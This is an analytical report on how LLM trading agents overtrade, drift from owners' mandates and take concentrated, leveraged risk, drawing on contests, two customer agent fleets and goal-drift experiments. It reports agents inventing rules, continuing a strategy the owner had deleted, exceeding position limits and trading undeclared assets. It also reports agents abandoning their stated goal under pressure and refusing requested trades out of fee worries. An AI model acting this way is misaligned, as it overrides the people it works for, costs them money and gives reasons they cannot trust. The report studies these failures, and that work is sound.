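Luck alone can produce large gaps between results. In Wang's test, two runs of the same model over the same period that differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a run, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Luck matters even more in shorter tests. If the Hong Kong accounts had been as steady as Wang's, an agent would have needed an edge of about 42 percent a year to stand out from luck over six weeks. Leverage widens the margin of error further. In Alpha Arena, DeepSeek was 22 percent ahead at the time of BestHub's figures but finished 5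 percent ahead only days later.

Rankings in simulated contests can also depend on how the organisers assume orders will fill. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran five language-model strategies and seven conventional ones over identical price paths, with twelve decisions each, and compared their rankings under nearly perfect fills with their rankings under delays and trading costs. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.82 in calm markets but only 0.21 in volatile ones, though both figures are very uncertain. The language-model strategies completed slightly fewer trades than the conventional ones (15 to 18, compared with 18 to 20), but this shows little restraint because almost all the conventional strategies rebalanced at every opportunity.

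Nof1 acknowledged that the period was short, the sample was small and its prompt may have affected the results. By May 2026 it was preparing a second season in which models could search the web and think for longer, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

### Two fleets of customers' agents

The contests gave every model the same instructions, but customers each give their agents different ones. The most detailed records of how agents behave when instructions vary come from DX Research Group, a company that has run two large groups of agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes both groups.

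The memecoin fleet ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Customers put real money into 3,505 accounts, and an agent in each account traded twelve memecoins, cryptocurrencies that depend on popularity and usually have no business behind them. All the agents used the same Qwen model. About every five minutes, the harness called the model and required it to choose between buying, selling and doing nothing. Customers couldn't choose individual trades, but they typed a strategy and set five sliders, one of which controlled how actively the agent traded.

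The agents made roughly 300,000 transactions, or about 86 per account, and each trade cost 2.3 percent. The median account ended with about half of its starting value, and 16 percent of accounts made a profit. Both fees and falling memecoin prices could have contributed to the losses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of overtrading.

The futures fleet gives a clearer view of costs. Between 8 June and 15 August 2026, customers created more than 500 agents, with about 100 active at a time. They traded perpetual futures, mostly in simulated "paper" accounts that follow live prices. Most of the active agents used a newer Qwen model. The harness called each agent on a schedule, every 15 minutes to every four hours, or when a condition the agent had set was met. About one call in sixteen led to a trade.

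By 26 July, the futures fleet had lost $217,000 after fees of 5.5 basis points per side, and would have lost $148,000 without them. Fees therefore explain only about a third of the loss. Trading costs also explain only part of the poor results of Barber and Odean's investors after they moved online. With real money, the fleet's costs would have been higher, because its paper accounts left out slippage and the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other.

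Barton and colleagues grouped agents by trading style, prompt template and starting date, and found no group whose profits they could distinguish from chance.

In a short window ending on 15 August, positions that agents closed within an hour had a median loss of 0.15 percent of the account, while those they held for at least a day had a median gain of 0.23 percent. This is consistent with hasty trading losing money, but it doesn't prove it. An agent that sells whenever a price falls will hold its losing positions only briefly, even if holding them longer would have made the losses worse.

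Better evidence of overtrading comes from the reasons the agents gave. While preparing the memecoin fleet, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues examined reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer (*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, 2026). In some traces, the agent treated elapsed time as a reason to trade, noting for example that its last trade was six cycles (half an hour) ago. A memecoin doesn't become more likely to rise because half an hour has passed, so a trade made for that reason alone has no expected benefit to offset its 2.3 percent cost.

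The harness seems to have encouraged this habit. Each prompt included a record of recent decisions, and the model could treat their timing as a schedule. The developers told the model not to trade at fixed intervals and filtered repetitive entries out of its memory. Afterwards they saw less of this reasoning in their samples, though they give no figures.

The prompt's position limit caused a similar problem. It allowed agents to allocate "up to 33%" to a holding, but some treated this maximum as a target and traded back towards it in every cycle. A no-trade band around the target would have prevented most of the resulting trading costs.

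Customers could also cause extra trading without meaning to. In the futures fleet, agents set to a low trading frequency often traded far more than that if the owner's typed strategy called for it. The memecoin fleet's slider was more effective. At its lowest setting, insistent strategy text raised trading from 1.51 percent of calls to 3.95 percent, still far below the 16.8 percent at the highest setting. Both fleets offered the same kinds of controls, so owners couldn't have known from the settings screen which instruction their agent would follow.

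### When a fee warning stops an agent from trading

Agents can also avoid trading because of how the prompt presents the fee. In one version of the memecoin prompt, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and 3 percent of reasoning traces mentioned fees. The developers moved the sentence to the first paragraph and kept its wording, the model and the market the same. The share of traces that mentioned fees rose to 74 percent.

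An agent can mention a fee and still trade, and Barton and colleagues don't report how much the move alone changed trading. But they did find agents that would not act because of the fee. In an affected test group, fees were the main reason for 32.5 percent of the decisions to do nothing. After the developers rewrote the prompt to present the fee alongside the memecoins' typical daily price movements of 10 to 50 percent, that share fell below 10 percent.

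The developers called this behaviour "fee paralysis" and treated it as a fault, which it was for customers who wanted to own memecoins and were left holding cash. But holding cash may have been better for customers who mainly wanted to make money, since the agents had no demonstrated edge and the median account later lost half its value.

The developers' comparison of the fee with daily price movements is also a poor guide to whether a trade is worthwhile. A memecoin that moves 30 percent in a day offers a large profit only to someone who can predict the direction. If a rise and an equal fall are equally likely, the expected gain before fees is zero, so the expected loss is the 2.3 percent fee. A prompt that makes the fee look small beside the price movement could therefore lead an overly cautious agent to overtrade.

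### Is the model or the harness responsible?

The amount of trading varies widely between models run in the same harness. The most active model in Zhu and colleagues' test had seven times the turnover of the least active, and trade counts in the Hong Kong contest varied at least fivefold. Gemini models were among the most active in Alpha Arena, in Hong Kong and in the Chinese share test, which suggests that they tend to trade often across different markets and software.

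Changing the harness can matter just as much. In the memecoin fleet, where every agent used the same model, the activity slider produced a sixfold difference in how often they traded. DeepSeek had made only nine trades when BestHub counted them during Alpha Arena, but it made over 1,000 in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong trades were made by a newer version of the model, in different markets and over a longer period.

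Turnover can also depend on details unrelated to the trading instructions, such as whether the agent sees company names and dates. In Wang's run records, GPT-5.6 Luna placed an average of 161 orders per run when the harness hid this information and 71 when it showed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead placed about a fifth more orders with the real names. In shorter tests by Zhu and colleagues, hiding names and dates raised Claude Opus 4.7's yearly turnover from about 11 to 37, while GPT-5.5's barely changed. The high turnover figures in the Chinese test, where all names were hidden, may therefore overstate how much some of those models would trade in a real account.

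There is little evidence on newer models, and it doesn't yet show that they choose better trades. Under the same prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 placed 114 orders across Wang's three periods, compared with 662 for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 avoided overtrading, but it left most of the account in cash, and the comparison used only one run per period.

In June 2026, DX Research Group gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models the same 416 situations recorded from its live system. Barton and colleagues measured how far each decision fell short of the best one available, and the average shortfall was almost identical for the three models. In a second test, they removed the option of doing nothing and repeated each situation three times. Fable's choice varied in 35 percent of situations, and the Qwen models' choices varied in 90 to 95 percent. A model whose choices vary this much could buy and sell the same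 asset repeatedly in a live account, but the replay didn't test that.

The 416 decisions cost about $204 with Fable and $8 with the cheaper Qwen model, or 49 cents and 2 cents each. At those prices, an agent that made a decision every hour would cost about $4,300 a year with Fable and $170 with Qwen. On a $10,000 account, the Fable agent would need an edge of 43 percent a year to cover the cost of its decisions, which its owner would pay whether or not it traded.

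## Strategy drift: how trading departs from the owner's instructions

Strategy drift is an unauthorised departure from the owner's mandate, either in what the agent holds or in how it trades. If the mandate puts 20 percent of an account in ROAR and the agent builds the holding up to 45 percent, the portfolio has drifted. This can happen even when the agent trades rarely and at low cost. An agent that trades every day when its owner asked for one trade a month has also drifted, even if its holdings match the mandate at the end of each day.

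### Changes that only look like drift

Prices change a portfolio's weights without anyone trading. Suppose an owner puts $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and the shares then rise by 50 percent. The account now holds $9,000 of shares out of $13,000, so the 60/40 split has become 69/31. If the owner told the agent to buy and then leave the account alone, the agent has done its job. If the owner told it to keep the split near 60/40, the price rise itself isn't drift, but leaving the split uncorrected for months is.

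Owners can also authorise changes in advance. A mandate to hold between 50 and 70 percent in shares, depending on the outlook, allows the agent to raise the holding from 55 to 68 percent in an afternoon.

A strategy can stop working, or never work, even when the agent follows it exactly. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four agents that their own company, Hygentra, ran between February and August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrency futures. The busiest agent kept to its risk rules nearly as closely as the others, but lost an average of 0.043 percent per trade over 1,507 trades. Even if no loss had gone beyond the preset exit price, it would have lost 0.023 percent per trade. The owner of an agent like this needs a different strategy, because stricter enforcement would not make the current one profitable.

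Finally, an agent's choices can vary at random, as they did when Fable and the Qwen models faced the same situations repeatedly. An agent with permission to buy any of fifty large companies may pick different ones each time it runs while staying within its mandate. To show that its behaviour has changed over time, a researcher would have to repeat the same decision many times early on and again later, then check whether the distribution of answers had changed.

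### Measuring the distance from the mandate

When a mandate sets target weights, a simple formula measures how far the holdings are from them:

distance = ½ × the sum of |actual weight − target weight| over all assets

In the 60/40 example, shares are 9.2 percentage points above target and bonds are 9.2 points below. The differences add up to 18.4 points, which is halved because every excess in one asset has a matching shortfall elsewhere. The result, 9.2 percent, is the part of the account that would have to be moved between assets to restore the targets. On a $13,000 account, the owner would sell $1,200 of shares and buy $1,200 of bonds.

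When a mandate allows a range of portfolios, the sensible measure of drift is the distance from the actual portfolio to the nearest permitted one, which is zero anywhere inside the range.

The formula doesn't distinguish authorised changes from unauthorised ones, so the 9.2 points could be drift or the result of following the owner's instructions. It also treats all assets as equally different from each other. Replacing a fund worth 60 percent of the account with a nearly identical fund from another company gives a distance of 60 points but hardly changes the risk, while moving 10 percent from government bonds into a memecoin gives a distance of only 10 points. Nor does the formula measure how the agent trades, so an agent that trades all day and returns to its targets by evening has a distance of zero.

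*CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage portfolios, also tries to cover conduct. It scores the consistency of each round of decisions from 0 to 1 by averaging four components: stability of investment style, steadiness of turnover, adherence to the agent's own signals, and alignment with the mandate. If the score drops below 0.7, the system warns the agent and halves the largest change it can make to any one holding. Because the score is an average, an agent with zero for alignment with its mandate and perfect marks on the other three components would score 0.75 and get no warning. That exact combination is unlikely, but an average can hide a serious failure, so an owner would do better to look at the components separately.

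### Drift in professionally managed funds

People who manage money for others drift too. Researchers call it style drift when a fund departs from the strategy set out in its prospectus, the legal document that describes the fund to investors.

*Broken promises, competition, and capital allocation in the mutual fund industry* (Abis and Lines, 2024) grouped funds whose prospectuses describe similar strategies and compared each fund's holdings with its group's average. When a fund diverged from its group, investors took money out. But withdrawals can also force a fund to sell holdings, so a correlation alone wouldn't show whether the divergence caused the withdrawals or the reverse. The paper therefore used instrumental variables, a method that isolates the changes in holdings that withdrawals didn't cause.

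Investors thus appear to value a fund's adherence to its stated strategy, apart from its returns. But they also put money into funds that beat their group, so a manager who departs from the strategy and earns more as a result may not lose investment overall. The study measures how investors respond to divergence and doesn't show that divergence makes a fund riskier. A fund can also differ from its peers while following its own prospectus exactly.

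That last possibility is real, because prospectuses are loosely written. According to a commentary in a digest from the CFA Institute (2017), an association of investment professionals, the stated strategy is typically quite general and differs from the marketing material and what salespeople tell investors. The commentary adds that some investors may accept drift if they know about it and like the extra return. The owner of a trading agent can face the same confusion over which instructions count, as in the two fleets where slider settings and typed strategies sometimes conflicted.

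### A simulated fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether outside pressure could move an agent away from a written goal. Each model acted as portfolio manager at a fictional fund, Apex Capital. Its prompt set the goal of maximising profits in some runs and minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held in others. Each simulated quarter, the model received a budget and a list of shares with growth forecasts, and it could look up emissions and buy or sell shares. The two goals conflicted by design, since a polluting company might grow by 9 percent a quarter and a clean one by 1 or 2 percent.

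The pressure came through news and messages. A model with the emissions goal might read that a rival fund had dropped its environmental rules and earned more, or receive an email from a pension fund complaining about poor returns. None of these texts contained an instruction to change the goal. If the model began buying the wrong shares anyway, later articles praised the new direction.

Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure, and calculated two scores:

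wrong purchases = share of the budget spent on the right shares in the baseline − the same share in the test

failure to sell = share of the final portfolio in the wrong shares in the test − the same share in the baseline

If a model spent 80 percent of its budget on the right shares in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure, its wrong-purchase score was 0.2. Leaving money unspent also raised the score. The failure-to-sell score applied only when the model began the test period holding the wrong shares.

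Both formulas count a negative result as zero. If a model's runs differ from the baseline only by chance, the differences in its favour become zeros while the others still count, so the average score is above zero. Small scores are therefore weak evidence of drift, but such chance differences couldn't produce the largest scores.

The four models, all released in 2024, drifted a good deal when the prompt only stated the goal. Wrong-purchase scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did worst on the profit goal. When Arike and colleagues added to the prompt that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other, scores fell for every model, in most cases to very low levels. But because the baseline runs all used this stronger prompt, the high scores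 reflect both the pressure and the weaker wording, and the design can't separate the two effects.

In a harder version, the prompt told the models to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions and sell the heavy polluters. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the models drifted afterwards, even with the strong wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, and after 64 quarters it showed only a slight failure to sell the heavy polluters.

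Failing to sell old shares was generally a larger problem than buying the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost none of the wrong shares after the switch, but it kept more of the old ones the longer the first phase lasted. As a result, its portfolio as a whole did not follow the mandate, even though its new purchases did.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the models drifted because the goal, stated at the start, had become too distant in a very long text. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which suggests that distance was not the main cause. When they instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the models' own past replies with nonsense, the models drifted more as the number of nonsense replies grew. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though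 most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

### Newer models that inherit an old record

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the state of the portfolio each quarter to measure drift. When the whole budget is invested, their score equals the distance defined above, with a target of 100 percent in the right shares.

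With profit as the goal, every newer model stayed at or near zero drift through 30 quarters of pressure. Menon and colleagues had made the prompt more explicit than Arike's strong version, which may explain some of the improvement. But the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted with the same prompt.

In a further test, the newer models took over an account from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters, with its full record of messages and trades. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both reliable on their own, continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude, which write out their thinking before acting, usually identified the right goal but had trouble bringing the portfolio back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All the models took over from the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might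 have changed their ranking.

Old holdings were also a problem when the goal changed partway through. Most models that took over a long record invested each new budget in the right shares but kept the old ones. Only GPT-5.1 reliably sold off the old shares within ten quarters. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini recovered completely when the prompt explicitly counted existing shares as part of the money it had to invest, but not when the prompt left this out. Some of what looks like drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of an incomplete instruction.

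Menon and colleagues also ran a test close to what an ordinary owner might do. They had the models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal to low emissions by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. They left the earlier conversation unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did too.

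The situation tested in the experiments with an inherited record could arise in a real account. An owner who replaces a cheap model with a better one but keeps the saved history gives the new model a record to imitate. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. In a simulated hospital queue, where the models only had to sort patients by a rule, most of them recovered after inheriting the same kind of record.

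### Does repeating the mandate help?

If agents lose track of their instructions, an obvious remedy is to repeat them. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, each managing $10,000 in cash and a single invented stock for 200 days. A cautious agent was supposed to hold 100 percent cash, a balanced one 50 percent and a growth-seeking one 20 percent. One version received its instructions only in the system prompt, while the other also received a short reminder with each day's data.

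In a flat market, agents were on average 34 points from their target cash share with the reminder and 39 points without it. The reminder moved the cautious agent closer to its target in 17 of the 18 models, but moved the growth-seeking agent further away in 16. The latter result is less surprising because that agent's reminder included the words "CHASE THE BIG WINS".

Safder and colleagues' design only weakly supports their conclusion that mandates lose influence as market information accumulates. They describe the agent without reminders as stateless. Each day it saw the full system prompt and that day's data but nothing from earlier days, so a buildup of old text could not have weakened the mandate. The growth-seeking agent's instructions also never mentioned 20 percent cash, so its distance from that figure partly reflects how the researchers interpreted "growth".

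Their main evidence is a simulated crash, in which the gap in losses between the two versions grew 4.4-fold from the first quarter of the test to the last. They argue that a fixed difference in risk would have produced a constant gap, but in a falling market it would produce a growing one. If one agent always has 60 percent in shares and another always has 50, the first will have lost about 0.2 percentage points more than the second after a 2 percent fall, and about 2 points more after a 20 percent fall.

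The experiment does show that a blunt reminder changes what an agent does. Whether the change helps depends on what the reminder tells it.

### Invented rules and deleted instructions

The records of deployed agents show a kind of drift that the simulations weren't designed to detect. While testing the memecoin fleet before launch, Barton and colleagues found agents justifying sales with rules nobody had written, such as "Rule A" and "Hierarchy rule #2". Invented rules appeared in 57 percent of sell decisions. Other agents referred to a "buffer rebuild" or a "mandatory redeployment" of idle money, which neither the owner nor the developers had requested.

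The developers removed legal-sounding wording from the prompt, told the model not to invent thresholds or named rules, and added that its past decisions were background, not precedents. The figure fell to 3 percent.

That number is based on the reasons agents gave, which another language model classified. An agent told not to cite invented rules might make the same sale and give a different reason. Barton and colleagues don't report whether the sales changed, so the fall from 57 to 3 percent may overstate the improvement in trading.

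The problem persisted after launch. In live trading with customers' money, Barton and colleagues found invented content behind 13.3 percent of trades at first and 6.1 percent three weeks later, with no change to the prompt. Among decisions to do nothing, the rate stayed between 41 and 54 percent. Doing nothing for an invented reason incurs no fee, but it can keep an owner out of a position they asked for.

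The model also treated other numbers in the prompt as targets, as it had with the 33 percent position limit. In one test version, the developers gave it rough percentages for how often to do nothing at each setting of the activity slider. Agents at the highest setting traded on only 8.3 percent of calls, while agents two settings lower traded on 10.7 percent. The slider worked properly again once the developers replaced the numbers with comparative wording.

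In the most striking case, from the futures fleet, an owner deleted a strategy and the agent kept using it. The agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under the deleted strategy and was still citing it three weeks later. Barton and colleagues describe only this one agent in detail, so the case shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### How a past choice becomes a rule

An agent that follows instructions its owner has deleted is most likely getting them from its memory. If it has copied a strategy into its own notes, deleting the original from the settings page doesn't remove the copy, and the harness can keep adding that copy to the prompt.

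The same mechanism can create a rule that the owner never gave. Suppose an agent must keep 80 percent of an account in HMNI. One day HMNI falls 8 percent on news of an accounting investigation, and the agent decides to sell half. The harness saves the note "Sold half of HMNI after 8% fall." The agent later restores the position. A month afterwards, HMNI falls 8 percent with the rest of the market, and the agent finds the note and sells half again. The harness saves a second note, and when the agent next shortens its memory, it merges the two into "Sell half of HMNI after an 8% fall." The merged note omits the investigation, which was the only reason for the first sale. Each time the agent follows this rule, HMNI's share of the account falls about 40 percentage points below the owner's mandate, although no single step looks like disobedience.

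This example is invented, but each step resembles something in the evidence. Arike's models imitated their own earlier behaviour, and the memecoin agents cited past decisions as though they were binding. In the futures fleet, agents carried out 77,269 operations on their memory files. About two-thirds were attempts to condense the file, and 40 percent of those attempts made it longer. Some notes falsely recorded income from payments that the simulated accounts never made.

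Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, but the correlation was weak (−0.2), and losses may have prompted the extra notes.

The developers of the memecoin fleet limited the agents' memory to recent actions, current holdings and active strategies, each labelled with its source. They had found that retrieving older text tended to make the agents fabricate more, because the market and the owner's settings had usually changed since the text was written. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on monitoring trading agents, an agent's stored beliefs can also be corrupted without setting off any risk control. For example, a sale of HMNI based on a false rule is still an order of normal size in a permitted share, which makes the error hard for ordinary safeguards to catch.

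### What this means for unattended trading

Trading agents do not always drift from their instructions. *LiveOption* (2026) tested agents that held shares and traded options on them over 250 trading days. Only one model, under one mandate, stayed away from its target exposure for long. In the other cases, shortfalls occurred mostly in the first days, while the agents were still buying their opening positions.

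Hygentra's four agents also kept most of their rules. Naja and colleagues found that 97.5 percent of total losses fell within the limits the agents had set when they opened each position, and no agent took more risk after losing. However, the company was assessing its own product, and its trading software carried out the exits, so the loss figure is mainly a test of the software. The agents broke some of the rules that depended more on the model. One agent exceeded its maximum of five open positions for 28 days, reaching seven. The agents also made 165 trades, about 6 percent of the total, in two cryptocurrencies missing from their declared list of assets, and none of the company's five tests of rule-following checked that list.

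Drift is by definition exposure the owner didn't agree to, but it needn't lose money or make returns more variable. The agent that broke the position limit was the most profitable of the four, and trades in XRP, one of the undeclared currencies, made money for every agent. But when Arike's models switched from pursuing profit to pursuing low emissions, they moved into companies with slower forecast growth, which cost the fund money whether or not it made the portfolio more volatile.

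None of this research measures what happens when people review less. Arike's and Menon's simulations vary the pressure, the wording and the model's history, but no run has a person checking the trades, so the unattended runs can't be compared with supervised ones. The simulations also apply unusually heavy, one-sided pressure, such as a stream of emails from angry pension trustees. An agent managing one person's savings will read plenty of alarming news, but it won't get emails like these.

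The experiments are more useful for showing where a reviewer would have to look. An agent that fails to sell places no order, so the owner gets no notification and has nothing to approve. In Menon's harder test, a reviewer could have checked every purchase the models made and found them all correct while much of the portfolio remained in the wrong shares. To find that kind of drift, the reviewer has to compare the whole account with the mandate.

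Human intervention is not always enough either. The owner in the futures fleet decided against a strategy and deleted it, but the agent kept using it. The settings page would have shown that the strategy was gone, and its continued use was visible only in the reasons the agent gave for its trades.

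## Concentration and position size: how an automated portfolio becomes riskier than it looks

An agent can follow its mandate exactly and still build a portfolio that is riskier than its owner realises. This can happen through concentration, when a portfolio's result depends on a few positions or on positions that move together. Concentration can also develop across accounts. If thousands of agents hold the same asset and its price falls, their owners all lose money on the same day, and the agents may all try to sell at once.

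### How many holdings a portfolio really has

A list of ten holdings can describe a well-spread portfolio or one that depends almost entirely on a single share. The effective number of holdings tells them apart:

effective number = 1 ÷ the sum of the squared weights

Ten equal positions each have a weight of 0.1. The squared weights add up to 0.1, so the effective number of positions is 10. If one position is 55 percent of the portfolio and nine others are 5 percent each, the squared weights add up to 0.325, nearly all of it from the largest position, and the effective number is about 3.

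The formula treats every holding as a separate bet, which can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent told to invest in the AI supply chain buys equal amounts of ten chip companies, and each share has a standard deviation of 30 percent a year. If the shares moved independently, the portfolio's standard deviation would be about 9.5 percent. But shares in one industry tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between each pair is 0.6, where 0 means no relation and 1 means moving in step, the portfolio's standard deviation is 24 percent. The ten shares then spread risk only as well as 1.6 independent ones. Adding more chip companies would hardly help, because at that correlation even a thousand would spread risk only as well as about 1.7 independent shares.

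The formula can also make a safe portfolio look concentrated. An account that holds only a broad index fund has an effective number of 1, even though the fund may own hundreds of companies.

### Leverage and liquidation

Weights show how a portfolio divides its money but not its leverage, which is the size of its positions compared with the money behind them. If an agent puts up $1,000 to take a $5,000 position, its leverage is 5. A 1 percent fall in the price costs $50, or 5 percent of the money behind the position, and a 20 percent fall would cost all of it. The exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, the position a little before that point so that the loss doesn't exceed the $1,000. The fall that triggers liquidation is roughly 1 divided by the leverage, or about 50 percent at a leverage of 2 and 10 percent at a leverage of 10.

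Liquidation turns a temporary fall into a permanent loss. If a price drops 20 percent on Monday and recovers by Friday, an owner without leverage has lost nothing, but an owner with a leverage of 5 has lost the whole $1,000 because the position was liquidated before the price recovered.

### The same leverage for calm and wild assets

A leverage of 5 is much more dangerous in a volatile asset than in a calm one, because a 20 percent fall is far more likely. The agents in DX Research Group's futures fleet took no account of this. Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 positions that the agents closed between 8 June and 24 July 2026. For each position, they measured how much the asset's price had varied from hour to hour over the day before the agent opened it. They sorted the positions into six equal groups, from calmest to most volatile.

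| Group | Hourly volatility (basis points) | Median leverage | Leverage for equal risk | Median position | Median return (basis points) | Liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 30.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | $3,500 | −10.6 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 49.2 | 5.0 | 3.1 | $4,000 | −34.3 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 70.3 | 5.0 | 2.2 | $5,000 | −44.5 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 93.9 | 5.0 | 1.6 | $5,140 | −49.0 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 121.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | $5,405 | −54.9 | 3.6% |
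| Wildest | 175.2 | 5.0 | 0.9 | $5,000 | −98.2 | 4.3% |

Median leverage was 5 in every group. At that leverage, a typical hourly price move of 0.31 percent in the calmest group changed the money behind a position by about 1.5 percent. In the wildest group, a typical move of 1.75 percent changed it by 8.8 percent. To keep risk in the wildest group at the calmest group's level, the agents would have needed a leverage of about 0.9, which means trading without borrowing. The median position was also larger in the wilder groups than in the calmest one.

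If each hour's move is independent of the last, a typical daily move is about 4.9 times the hourly one. That is 1.5 percent in the calmest group and 8.6 percent in the wildest. The 20 percent fall that wipes out a position is therefore 13 times a typical daily move in the calmest group, but only 2.3 times in the wildest.

This fleet had no demonstrated edge in any kind of asset, so its extra risk in volatile assets can't be defended as a reasonable exchange for higher expected returns.

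Returns were worst in the most volatile group, even when Barton and colleagues left out the liquidated positions. They attribute this to position size, because the agents' choices of what to buy looked about equally good in every group when tested with the same fixed exit prices. But some of the decline would have occurred anyway, since an agent that loses money on average will usually lose more per trade in assets whose prices move more. Across the groups, the median loss grew about ninefold while volatility grew nearly sixfold.

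The liquidation rate rose sharply over the first three groups and then levelled off, so volatility alone can't explain the pattern. Only 3.2 percent of positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74 percent of the money lost on losing trades.

Most of these accounts were simulated, and the simulation closed failing positions later than the real exchange would have. A liquidation didn't empty the account, though, because the agent could lose only the money set aside for that position. For a $5,000 position with a leverage of 5, that is $1,000, or a tenth of a simulated account's starting $10,000. In a short window in August, the median account's total exposure was about 10 percent of its value, more than four times the figure for a sample of people trading on the same exchange.

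### Risk that the owner sets in advance

The agents' leverage depended mostly on how customers configured them. Each step on the five-step risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4, and when a customer typed a figure for leverage, the agent usually stayed near it. No market condition that Barton and colleagues measured had a comparable effect. If a customer chose a leverage of 5 with bitcoin in mind, an agent following that instruction would therefore use about the same leverage on an asset several times as volatile, which would be a much larger risk.

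Liquidations were also concentrated among agents that followed a momentum strategy, which means buying what has been rising, and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held about 11 percent of the positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations (62 percent). Roughly 18 percent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4 percent of other agents' positions.

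Seventy different agents had that combination of settings, so this wasn't the work of a few faulty ones. The momentum strategy wasn't enough on its own either, since momentum agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations. At an 18 percent rate, they would have had about 75. But customers chose their own settings, and those who wanted the most frequent trading may also have typed more reckless strategies, so a lower frequency setting might not have protected them.

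To make the agents more careful, the developers required them to calculate, before opening a position, how far the price would have to move to trigger liquidation. The agents did so in only 45 percent of cases, and it made no difference to position size. Positions for which an agent stated the distance were liquidated more often (5.8 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the others). Barton and colleagues suggest that agents stated the distance mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade, which would mean that the calculation did not cause the extra liquidations, although it failed to prevent them.

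### How the display shapes the choice

The harness also affected which assets the agents bought. Each prompt in the futures fleet listed nine assets: the three with the largest gains, the three with the largest losses and the three with the most trading. Agents could choose from about a hundred markets, so random picks would have been listed assets about 9 percent of the time. The agents picked listed assets 46.5 percent of the time.

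That gap doesn't prove that the list influenced the agents, who might have picked the biggest gainers anyway because they favour assets that are rising fast. To test this, Barton and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary cut-off. The list includes the asset with the third-largest gain but not the one with the fourth-largest, even though their gains are usually very similar. If agents cared only about gains, their interest would decline gradually from one rank to the next, so a sudden drop between third and fourth place would suggest that the list influenced them.

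Choices dropped at the cut-off, with agents picking the third-ranked asset 290 times and the fourth-ranked one 160 times. After allowing for the gradual decline in choices with rank, Barton and colleagues estimate that being in the list made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen (margin of error 1.49 to 2.06). The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off, and they found no difference in market conditions between assets just above and just below it. The estimate applies only to assets near the cut-off, so it doesn't measure how much of the overall preference for listed assets came from the list.

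A list of recent gainers also encourages agents to buy what has just gone up. They were about two and a half times as likely as chance would predict to open positions in assets that had risen by more than 0.75 percent in the past hour. Over the next hour, their picks from this group did slightly worse than random picks from the same group.

An owner who reads only the mandate wouldn't know about any of this. The developers' decision to show three gainers instead of ten helped determine what went into every customer's account. It also pushed the agents towards the same assets, because they all saw lists built the same way.

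### When thousands of agents buy the same thing

The clearest case of agents crowding into one asset comes from the memecoin fleet. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of its 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within an hour. By comparison, each token averaged roughly 50 trades an hour over the whole contest. The agents could not message each other.

Crowding of this kind costs money even if nobody uses leverage. Early buyers push the price up, so later ones pay more, and when they all sell, early sellers push the price down, so later ones receive less. Leverage adds the danger of forced sales. If a thousand agents buy at about the same price with a leverage of 5, a 20 percent fall liquidates all of them. Their forced sales push the price down further, which can liquidate others who bought lower. An owner looking at one account with ten different holdings would see no sign of the crowding.

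Barton and colleagues do not identify a single cause of the rush into FEET. At least four causes are possible, and each would need a different remedy.

Shared instructions can lead many agents to make the same trade, as happened in a test before launch. The contest regularly eliminated the smallest token and compensated its holders, so holding a token about to be eliminated could be better than selling it. But when the price of a token called DOGPANTS crashed during its elimination, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The prompt they had all read described the crash before the compensation. The developers largely fixed the problem by putting the compensation first, after which agents in the affected group kept 78 percent of their money invested, up from 43 percent.

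Another possibility is that the agents reached the same conclusion separately because they all read the same prices and trading volumes at nearly the same time. The effect of the list in the futures fleet makes this plausible.

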